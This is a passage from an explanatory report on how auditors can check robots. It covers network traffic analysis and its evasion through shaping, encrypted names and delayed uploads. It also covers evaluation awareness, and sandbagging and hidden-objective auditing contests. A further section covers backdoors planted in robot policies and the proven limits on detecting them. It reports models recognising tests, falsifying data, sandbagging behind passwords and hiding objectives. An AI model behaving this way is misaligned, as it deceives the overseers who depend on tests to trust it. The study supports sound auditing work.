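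*A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) notes that traffic shaping at a home's gateway hides activity only from observers outside, while shaping inside the device also hides it from observers on the local network. An owner who installs a shaping gateway can therefore still record the robot's unshaped traffic before it reaches the gateway, but not if the maker builds shaping into the robot.

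In the strictest scheme, every device sends packets at the same fixed rate, with sizes that reveal nothing about their contents. *Classification of Encrypted IoT Traffic Despite Padding and Shaping* (Engelberg and Wool, 2021) states that an outside observer could then infer at most how many devices were active.

Even when a robot pads its traffic to a constant rate, a byte count still shows the most data it could be sending, because padding can only add data. A robot that sends a constant 2 kilobits a second cannot be sending live video. But a constant megabit a second, or 10.8 gigabytes a day, is enough for clear video around the clock, and the auditor can't tell whether the packets contain video or filler.

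### What the defences cost a robot arm

Tang and colleagues tested both kinds of defence on their recordings of the Kinova arm. Their program had recognised the arm's four actions 97% of the time. The padding defence increases each packet's size to a multiple of a chosen number of bytes, so if that number is 500, a 360-byte packet grows to 500 bytes. The constant-rate defence sends packets at fixed intervals, padding short ones, splitting long ones where time allows, and sending dummies when there is no data to send.

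| Defence | Recognition accuracy (guessing gives 25%) | Extra bandwidth | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| Padding to multiples of 800 bytes | About 70% | About 700% | None |
| Padding to multiples of 1,000 bytes | About 40% | More than 700% | None |
| Constant rate, one packet every 0.1 milliseconds | About 30% | Probably about 478 times | Not measured |

Tang and colleagues report a 478-fold bandwidth overhead for a packet interval of 10 milliseconds, which is hard to believe. At that interval, even 1,000-byte packets would total only 100 kilobytes a second, so the undefended arm would have averaged about 210 bytes a second, or two small packets. The figure probably belongs to the 0.1-millisecond interval. Tang and colleagues consider the overhead impractical in any case.

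Hiding the arm's traffic takes a lot of extra data because the arm can tolerate so little delay. Its controller runs 1,000 times a second, so the researchers set the acceptable delay at one millisecond. Suppose the defence sends one 300-byte packet every millisecond and the controller has a 900-byte message. Splitting the message into three would take three milliseconds, so the defence sends it whole, and an observer can see that it is larger than the other packets. At one packet every 0.1 milliseconds, the three pieces take 0.3 milliseconds and blend in. With longer intervals, the observer's accuracy fell below 40% only when the researchers also padded packets to 900 bytes. The shortest interval reduced it to about 30% at every packet size they tried. They suggest that the remaining accuracy comes from how long each action lasts, which the defence does not hide.

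These limits apply to an arm that takes its commands over a network. A household robot that runs its policy on board can delay its status reports for minutes. Shaping would therefore be much less disruptive for the robots whose traffic already reveals the least about their movements.

### Recognising devices despite padding

Engelberg and Wool studied a compromise that adds less traffic. Whenever a device is active, it sends 100 packets over a full second. It also sends a similar burst of dummy packets in a tenth of its idle seconds. The scheme adds between 1 and 80 random bytes to every packet. The researchers applied it to existing traffic recordings from 14 household devices, including a Roomba.

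They then counted how often each packet size occurred and compared the counts with those from known devices, using the cosine distance:

*d* = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* and *v* list the frequency of each packet size in the two recordings. The value of *d* is 0 if the proportions match exactly and 1 if the recordings have no size in common. After learning from three hours of traffic per device, the method identified all 14 devices from half an hour recorded on another day. Using only the gaps between packets, it identified just six. Adding up to 80 bytes to packets blurs the sizes, but a device that mostly sends 100-byte packets still looks different from one that mostly sends 1,000-byte packets.

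When the traffic of several devices was mixed behind a router, the method found the exact set of active devices in at least 75% of tests. A coarser padding scheme, which gives many packets the same size, cut that share to 8%.

A robot's owner already knows which device it is and wants to know when it is active. Engelberg and Wool could distinguish one-second windows of real activity from windows of dummy traffic with 81% accuracy. As with fingerprinting, though, most alarms would be false if the robot were seldom active. If every 1,000 seconds included one second of real activity and about 100 seconds of dummy traffic, and the method were equally accurate on both, only about 4% of the windows it labelled as real would contain real activity.

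The test was also closed-world, and the observer knew the padding scheme. When the researchers underestimated the amount of padding by 40 bytes, they identified 10 devices instead of 14. Success against the 2021 scheme does not show that an observer could overcome newer defences such as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025) and *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026).

### Destinations without readable names

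Auditors identify a server by the name in the DNS lookup or in the connection's opening messages, and encryption can now hide both.

With encrypted DNS, a device sends its lookups over an encrypted connection to a resolver, the server that answers them. The auditor can see that the device contacted the resolver but not which domain name it looked up. Android has supported encrypted DNS since 2018, and Firefox made it the default for American users in 2020.

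Encrypted Client Hello, a newer technique, encrypts the server name that a device sends when it opens a connection. The device uses a key that the server's operator publishes through DNS. The readable part of the message contains a general name shared by many of the operator's customers. Chrome and Firefox switched on support in 2023, and Cloudflare, which delivers a large share of the world's websites, offers the technique to its customers.

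A robot benefits from either technique only if its software supports it, and nobody appears to have published a count of the robots that do. Both are easier to add to new products than to old ones, so the long lists of destinations from earlier studies may be hard to reproduce on future robots.

If encryption hides both names, the auditor has only the registration record, which for a rented server may show only that the data went to Amazon. A traffic recording that shows no advertisers is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2019, when researchers measured the 81 household devices. The firmware may contain the missing names, unless the robot downloads its list of servers each time it starts.

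### Traffic that goes another way

A recording at the router also misses traffic that takes another route, such as NEO's 5G radio. A device without its own mobile contract may have other routes. Since 2021, Amazon Sidewalk has let compatible devices in the United States use a small part of the neighbours' internet connections through the neighbours' Echo speakers and Ring cameras. Amazon limits what each household shares to 500 megabytes a month, enough for about 185 hours of compressed speech. None of the robots described so far is known to use Sidewalk. An auditor can search for unexpected transmissions with a radio receiver, but in a block of flats it is hard to tell a robot's signal from those of the phones next door.

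A robot can also store data and send it later. Sixteen hours of compressed speech take about 43 megabytes, which a 10-megabit connection can upload in 35 seconds. An auditor who compares days when people talk with days when the room is silent would be misled if the robot sent Monday's speech on Thursday. Comparing whole months would help only if the robot holds data for less than a month. Data can also leave without any network when a technician takes the robot away for repair.

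Finally, an outside auditor cannot see what happens on the maker's servers. A cloud planner needs camera images to find a cup, so an upload during that task is expected. The maker might delete the images within a second or keep them for years to train other models. The packets would be the same either way, so more recording equipment in the house would not show which happened.

### Behaviour that changes under test

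An auditor with a complete recording can still draw the wrong conclusion if the robot behaved differently during the test. Programmers can write this behavior into the software deliberately, as Volkswagen did with its eng ​ine software, and an analyst may then find the rule in the code. A trained model can also learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone writing such a rule.

The best evidence comes from language models, which some companies use as robot planners. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published in November with the GPT-6.2 models, covers one of the strongest models available to the public. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz himself predicts that future versions will always know when they are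 being evaluated unless OpenAI changes its approach.

The system card for the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo also saw little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while a still earlier model had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo gave the low rates little weight because Astra so often recognised the test and the evaluators had only three days.

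Realistic tasks reduce models' awareness of being evaluated but don't eliminate it. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks its staff had previously given its models and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each, with another model simulating the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so replaying the tasks does not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in 2.8% of the same replays.

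A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. OpenAI writes elsewhere that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. This awareness may also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets outside the exercise when it had not been told whether the internet was off limits. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

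Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test can miss cases where the test affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely even when they never mention one. It also describes a model trained to add certain notes to its code during tests but not in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), internal measurements of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, regardless of what the models wrote.

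### Evidence from robots

The closest test on robots uses a simulated arm. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six vision-language models eleven ordinary jobs, each with a hidden danger. In one, the model has to clear away a knife, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. When early versions presented the danger at once, the models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs first.

In the final version, Alt could read the models' reasoning, which showed suspicion of a test in 19% of the runs that asked for a single answer and 6% of the runs in which the model controlled a robot step by step. Three of the models acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test, but Alt found no systematic effect on outcomes. Language models controlling robots can therefore suspect a test, at least in simulation, but it is not established that this changes what the robot does. No published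 study appears to have shown a physical robot with a learned policy recognising a safety test and behaving better because of it.

In Alt's main result, the share of runs with a dangerous action rose from 14% when the models answered questions in chat to 47% when they controlled the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models with openly available weights. If a maker shows auditors that its planner is safe in conversation, that may be weak evidence that the robot is safe, even if the model did not suspect it was being tested.

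The networks that control movement produce no written reasoning for an auditor to search, so the auditor could only compare the robot's behaviour in a test with its behaviour elsewhere.

### What an auditor can do

An auditor can respond by watching the robot for a long time in ordinary use without announcing it. Recording traffic at the router gives the robot little sign of a test, but reflective markers on its arms or a force gauge in its path might reveal one. In the 2019 study of household devices, six months of ordinary use revealed a doorbell's undocumented uploads. But by the rule of three, 180 days without a violation are still compatible with a rate of one every 60 days. The auditor also has poorer ground truth, because nobody records what the people in the house do.

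Buying a robot anonymously prevents its maker from supplying a specially prepared one. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, buys its test products anonymously in shops. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/1020 lets national authorities buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The maker could still change the software later if the robot's account or location identified the auditor.

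A robot given real chores may still recognize a test if its surroundings look like a laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the influence of the task from that of the surroundings for language models by running tasks from real use inside a test environment. An auditor could do the same with a robot by giving it identical chores in a laboratory and in a lived-in home. Any difference in the robot's behavior would need an explanation, but the cause could be innocent, such as better lighting.

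Using several observation points makes it harder for an event to escape notice. For example, a camera caught activations that smart speakers had not logged. But a router, a radio receiver and a camera in the house can't record what happens on the maker's servers. If the robot shapes its own traffic, a second recording point on the network won't reveal the original pattern either.

Auditors can also compare two robots of the same model, such as one registered to a known laboratory and one to an ordinary household. A difference is a reason to investigate but not proof of deception, because a new software version may have reached only one of them. Matching results are only weak evidence against deception, because both robots could contain the same hidden trigger. If a maker had altered one robot in every 100, two chosen at random would include an altered one only about 2% of the time. An auditor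 would need to choose 299 to have a 95% chance of including one.

An owner with a single robot can compare its current behavior with its past behavior. Engelberg and Wool used each device's usual packet sizes as a baseline and then added traffic from Mirai, malware that took over household devices by trying their default passwords. They detected at least 89% of the added activity on every device, with no false alarms. But Mirai's attacks look very different from a light bulb's normal traffic. A robot that began sending a few sentences of text inside its usual status reports would be much harder to catch.

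## What inspecting model weights adds and what it misses

An auditor who has copied a robot's policy weights onto another computer can test the policy on a million images without moving the robot. The auditor can also search systematically for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internal activity at every step from camera image to joint targets, and retrain the model to expose abilities that normal use does not reveal.

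Most research of this kind on robots concerns vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several are openly available, including OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters.

### Searching for bad inputs

An auditor who can only test a policy has to guess which images will make it fail. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how to change an image to make a failure more likely. Let *L*(*x*) measure how far the policy's movement is from the correct one when the camera shows image *x*. The gradient ∇*L*(*x*) lists how fast *L* rises as each number in the image increases. The auditor changes the image by a small step in that direction, with *η* setting the size of the step, and repeats the calculation:

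*x*′ = *x* + *η*∇*L*(*x*)

A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. With the weights, a computer can calculate the gradient with respect to all of them using about as much computation as a few runs of the policy. An auditor who could only submit images, changing one number at a time, would need 150,529 runs to estimate it. Other methods need far fewer runs but give a rougher estimate.

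*When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes such a search on robot models. The search uses gradients to design a patch, attached to the robot's arm for example, that pushes the model's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. An auditor could use the same method to estimate how badly a policy can behave.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) designs patches both with gradients and without them, by submitting images and reading the predicted movements. The second method still requires feeding chosen images into the policy, which a person can do with a copy of the weights but not by watching a robot in a kitchen. For an on-board policy, access to the weights therefore improves black-box testing too.

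### Reading internal activity

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar concepts inside robot models. Each active neuron in such a model adds a fixed list of numbers to the running calculation. The researchers compared these lists with the words in the model's vocabulary and picked out groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "low".

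They then forced each group to stay active while the model controlled a UR5, an industrial arm, as it moved soft toys. With the "low" neurons active, the arm carried a toy penguin along the lowest paths of any condition. With the "slow" neurons active, the model proposed the slowest movements, although the arm carried out the unmodified model's movements so that every version faced the same scenes. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Neurons chosen at random also made little difference, which suggests that the "low" and "slow" labels reflect what those neurons do. Each condition had only ten runs.

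*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows what internal readings can add to an ordinary test. When the researchers told a robot model called π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 simulated runs. Anyone able to give the model instructions could have discovered that. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, and it identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. The instruction had therefore reached the model's later layers but hardly affected its movements.

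A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activity during one task and inserted it while the model was attempting another. The movement followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and in 44 of 52 runs on a real arm. When the researchers moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for where the object had been in all 50 runs.

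They conclude that this activity represents fixed coordinates rather than a concept such as "the cup", which would explain why these models often fail when someone shifts an object slightly. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages, because the inserted activity replaced that of the last two of 18 layers. By then the model may have almost finished computing the movement, so the experiment partly resembles replaying a recorded movement. Without the insertion, the arm reached for the object in its new place.

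Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity *h* as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a pattern called a feature, and at any moment nearly all the strengths *f* are zero. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies this to robots. Some of its features switch on when the gripper is about to close on a black bowl.

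Researchers who use these tools have also documented their problems. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction, averaged over the planned movement. The autoencoder captured more than 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from about 90% to 3% because the averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept and task combinations, probably because the models spread each concept over several features. An auditor who disabled a suspicious feature and saw no change therefore could not conclude that it was harmless.

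Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons labelled "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models, tasks and times. An auditor would therefore have to recheck the labels after every update.

### Retraining

A model may have an ability it does not show, because its maker trained it not to or because it suppresses the ability under some conditions. If a little extra training makes the ability appear at full strength, the model probably had it already, since learning a difficult skill from scratch usually takes many examples.

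No published study appears to have used retraining to expose a hidden ability in a robot model. The closest work, *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026), instead trained robot models to drop unwanted behaviour, such as grasping a red cup when asked for a blue one. Removed behaviour can return after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that they fit on a smaller processor. Ranjan and Polyzou's method reduced this recovery by 55% compared with earlier methods, but they do not claim that it is certain to erase the behaviour. An auditor with the weights could quantize them and check whether behaviour that the maker says it has removed returns.

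### The case against black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for giving auditors the weights. They accept that black-box tests are useful but conclude that white-box access, which inspecting the weights requires, allows much closer scrutiny.

One argument for inspecting weights is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they tend to miss rare failures such as hidden triggers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point. But a gradient search, which requires access to the weights, also starts from inputs the auditor chose and covers only a tiny share of the rest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests, arguing that AI systems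 are easy to query repeatedly and that the results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice. That defence is weaker for a physical robot, which might take years to complete enough trials.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box results can mislead, because a developer who knows the tests can correct a model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping their tests secret. Inspecting the weights does not remove the risk, because a developer can also train a model to defeat known white-box tools.

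Another of their premises is that black-box access hides a system's parts. If a filter blocks a model's worst outputs, a tester cannot study the model on its own. A buyer might reasonably care only about the combined behaviour, since the filter comes with the product, but an update could change the filter. In a robot, an auditor would find such a filter in the firmware, not the weights.

Some researchers consider black-box explanations of a model's decisions unreliable, including the explanations that language models give of themselves. But people can also misuse internal evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), audit reports based on real internal measurements cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence, while those based on shuffled, irrelevant measurements cited 9.65. A long list of internal evidence can make a report look thorough without supporting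 its conclusions.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests do little to help developers repair a fault. This matters less to a buyer deciding whether to accept a robot, but a regulator may need to know whether a repair removed the cause or only the symptom.

Gradient-based search, which requires access to a model's weights, is clearly better for attacking image systems, but some black-box methods are competitive against language models. Attackers have also succeeded against closed models by developing an attack on an open model and transferring it. An outside auditor could use this method if a robot's policy resembled an openly available one.

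Their most distinctive claim is that white-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor fears that a chatbot panders to conservative or liberal users. If no classifier can tell the user's politics from the model's internal activity, the model has no basis for pandering. Similarly, a policy whose activity does not distinguish children from adults cannot base its actions on that difference. This conclusion depends on the quality of the classifier, because a simple one may miss a complicated pattern. Even if a classifier finds the distinction, the policy may not use it, just as π0.5 made little use of its instructions.

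Finally, they argue that retraining can reveal dormant abilities. The difficulty is that it can also teach new ones.

Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through a controlled interface or at the developer's site. Such arrangements are still uncommon. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide what access outsiders get to leading AI systems, and access to the systems' internals is very limited. The owner of a robot with readable weights may therefore be able to examine its model more closely than a professional evaluator can examine a leading chatbot.

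### Contests between auditors and altered models

Researchers have tested these arguments by planting a secret in a language model and asking auditors to find it. In an early contest, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, to detect models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, though the team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

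In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours. They could read test transcripts, try different prompts and study the models' internal activity, but they could not retrain the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and declared only Cedar fit for use, although it was a sandbagger that imitated a weaker model. They put a 95% chance on Yew being a sandbagger, when it was a harmless copy of a model they already had as a trusted reference, padded to look larger.

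Linear probes for deception picked out Cedar, but the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to one of the planted habits, an overuse of double negatives.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could retrain the models. Retraining Cedar on a single correct example restored its performance, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Their overall score rose only to two out of five, partly because they ran out of time. Later analysis showed that the same method would probably have exposed the other sandbagger, but it also improved harmless models. At noughts and crosses, one example brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

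The contest involved five models and one team of auditors, too few to show how often each method works. Sandbagging that depends on a password may also be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in other ways.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so they could repeat the contest many times. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 runs per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

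| Tools added to ordinary chat | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

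The three best tools were all black-box. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than chat, so the comparison partly measures how much help the agent had using each tool. On one group of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained hardest not to confess, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In their best case, they helped the agent find one behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but two black-box tools helped it do so in 15.

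Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also found in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that black-box methods worked best. They trained models to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. When they began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is", the auditor learned the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without activating the secret, so the tools have nothing to detect. In an earlier draft, these tools had looked unrealistically effective in one setting because training on narrow data had left unusually clear traces of the secret in the models.

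These successes do not transfer easily to robots. An auditor could try the same techniques on a planner that returns text, but they rely on the model completing sentences, which a network that outputs joint angles cannot do.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five black-box techniques detected a planted loyalty only when the auditors knew whom the model served. Knowing what activated it was not enough. Each technique had 30 attempts per model at each level of information, so by the rule of three, finding nothing in one set of 30 is compatible with a detection rate of up to 10%.

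### Triggers hidden in the weights

Since 2025, several research groups have planted hidden triggers in vision-language-action models. *BadVLA* (2025) reports triggers that worked reliably in simulation with little loss of normal performance, and *AttackVLA* (2025) includes tests on physical robots. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also controlled how the robot would fail, for example by making it grasp slightly to one side of an object, which an owner could easily mistake for poor calibration. These research demonstrations do not show that any maker has sold such a robot.

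An auditor with the weights can test far more inputs than one who has only the robot. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that there are mathematical limits to what this can reveal. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can make the network approve an application by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

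If the bank can only query the network, the company can hide such a trigger in any model. The method relies on digital signatures, which are also used to prove who approved a software update. The altered network responds to a valid signature hidden in the application. Without the signing key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the altered network and the original disagree, even if it can query both. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. It does not cover an auditor who reads the weights and might see the signature check there. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this kind of trigger can survive further training.

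They proved a stronger result for an auditor who has the network's full description, including its weights, and the training data. Let *h* be an honestly trained network, *h̃* one with a trigger, and *A* any efficient test that outputs 1 when it judges a network suspicious. The trigger is undetectable if, for every such test,

|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]| ≈ 0

No efficient test flags altered networks noticeably more often than unaltered ones. The company achieves this by following the agreed training method and tampering only with its random numbers, replacing them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern.

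This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, a method called random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen neurons. The proof also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the single-layer network, the problem is to find a small, fully connected group of points hidden in a large random graph. Cryptographers commonly assume that such problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

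Robot policies have many layers, and developers train them differently, so a trigger in a robot might still be detectable. But if the assumptions hold, no efficient test can find every trigger in every neural network. Triggers that an attacker plants by corrupting the training data are probably easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues think that existing statistical defences would expose many of them, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) claims in its title that they lack this mathematical protection.

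An owner may be able to disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the input, which can mask a trigger that changes the input very slightly. The owner has to know roughly how large the change might be, and too much noise would make the network useless. This defence would not work against a trigger as large as an object on the kitchen table.

### What the weights leave out

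Even a complete understanding of a policy would leave many questions about the robot unanswered. Casper and colleagues classify source code and details of how a system is used as "outside-the-box" information, separate from white-box access.

Inspecting a weights file does not establish which model the robot is running. Without remote attestation that covers the policy, an auditor may spend months on a file that the robot no longer loads, or on one of several that it switches between.

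Model weights also don't show where data goes, because a separate program may upload the camera images that the policy uses. Two robots with identical weights could therefore send different data to their makers. An auditor could discover the difference by counting bytes at the router.

If the planner runs in the cloud, its operator can change its behaviour without changing its weights, for example by rewriting the instructions sent with every request or by adding a filter. An auditor inspecting the weights would also need to see those instructions and filters. The planner's weights also would not reveal a mistake like DJI's, which let one customer access other people's vacuum cleaners. When a person steers the robot remotely, the policy may not be producing the movements.

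A separate safety controller can also override the policy. Suppose an auditor finds an image that makes the policy command a hand speed of 1.5 metres a second towards a person. For the arm in the earlier collision example, the standard contact model predicts a force of about 452 newtons on the chest, above the limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow. If the controller caps the speed at 0.5 metres a second, the predicted force falls to 151 newtons, so the robot stays within the limit despite the flaw in its policy.

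A robot can also fail when its model weights are sound. Ranjan and Polyzou point out that a robot policy works in a continuous loop with its surroundings, so its failures have to be judged by what the robot does. If a policy never commanded more than 0.5 metres a second but a faulty motor controller drove the arm faster, an auditor would find nothing wrong in the weights, though a force gauge would register the impact when the arm hit it.
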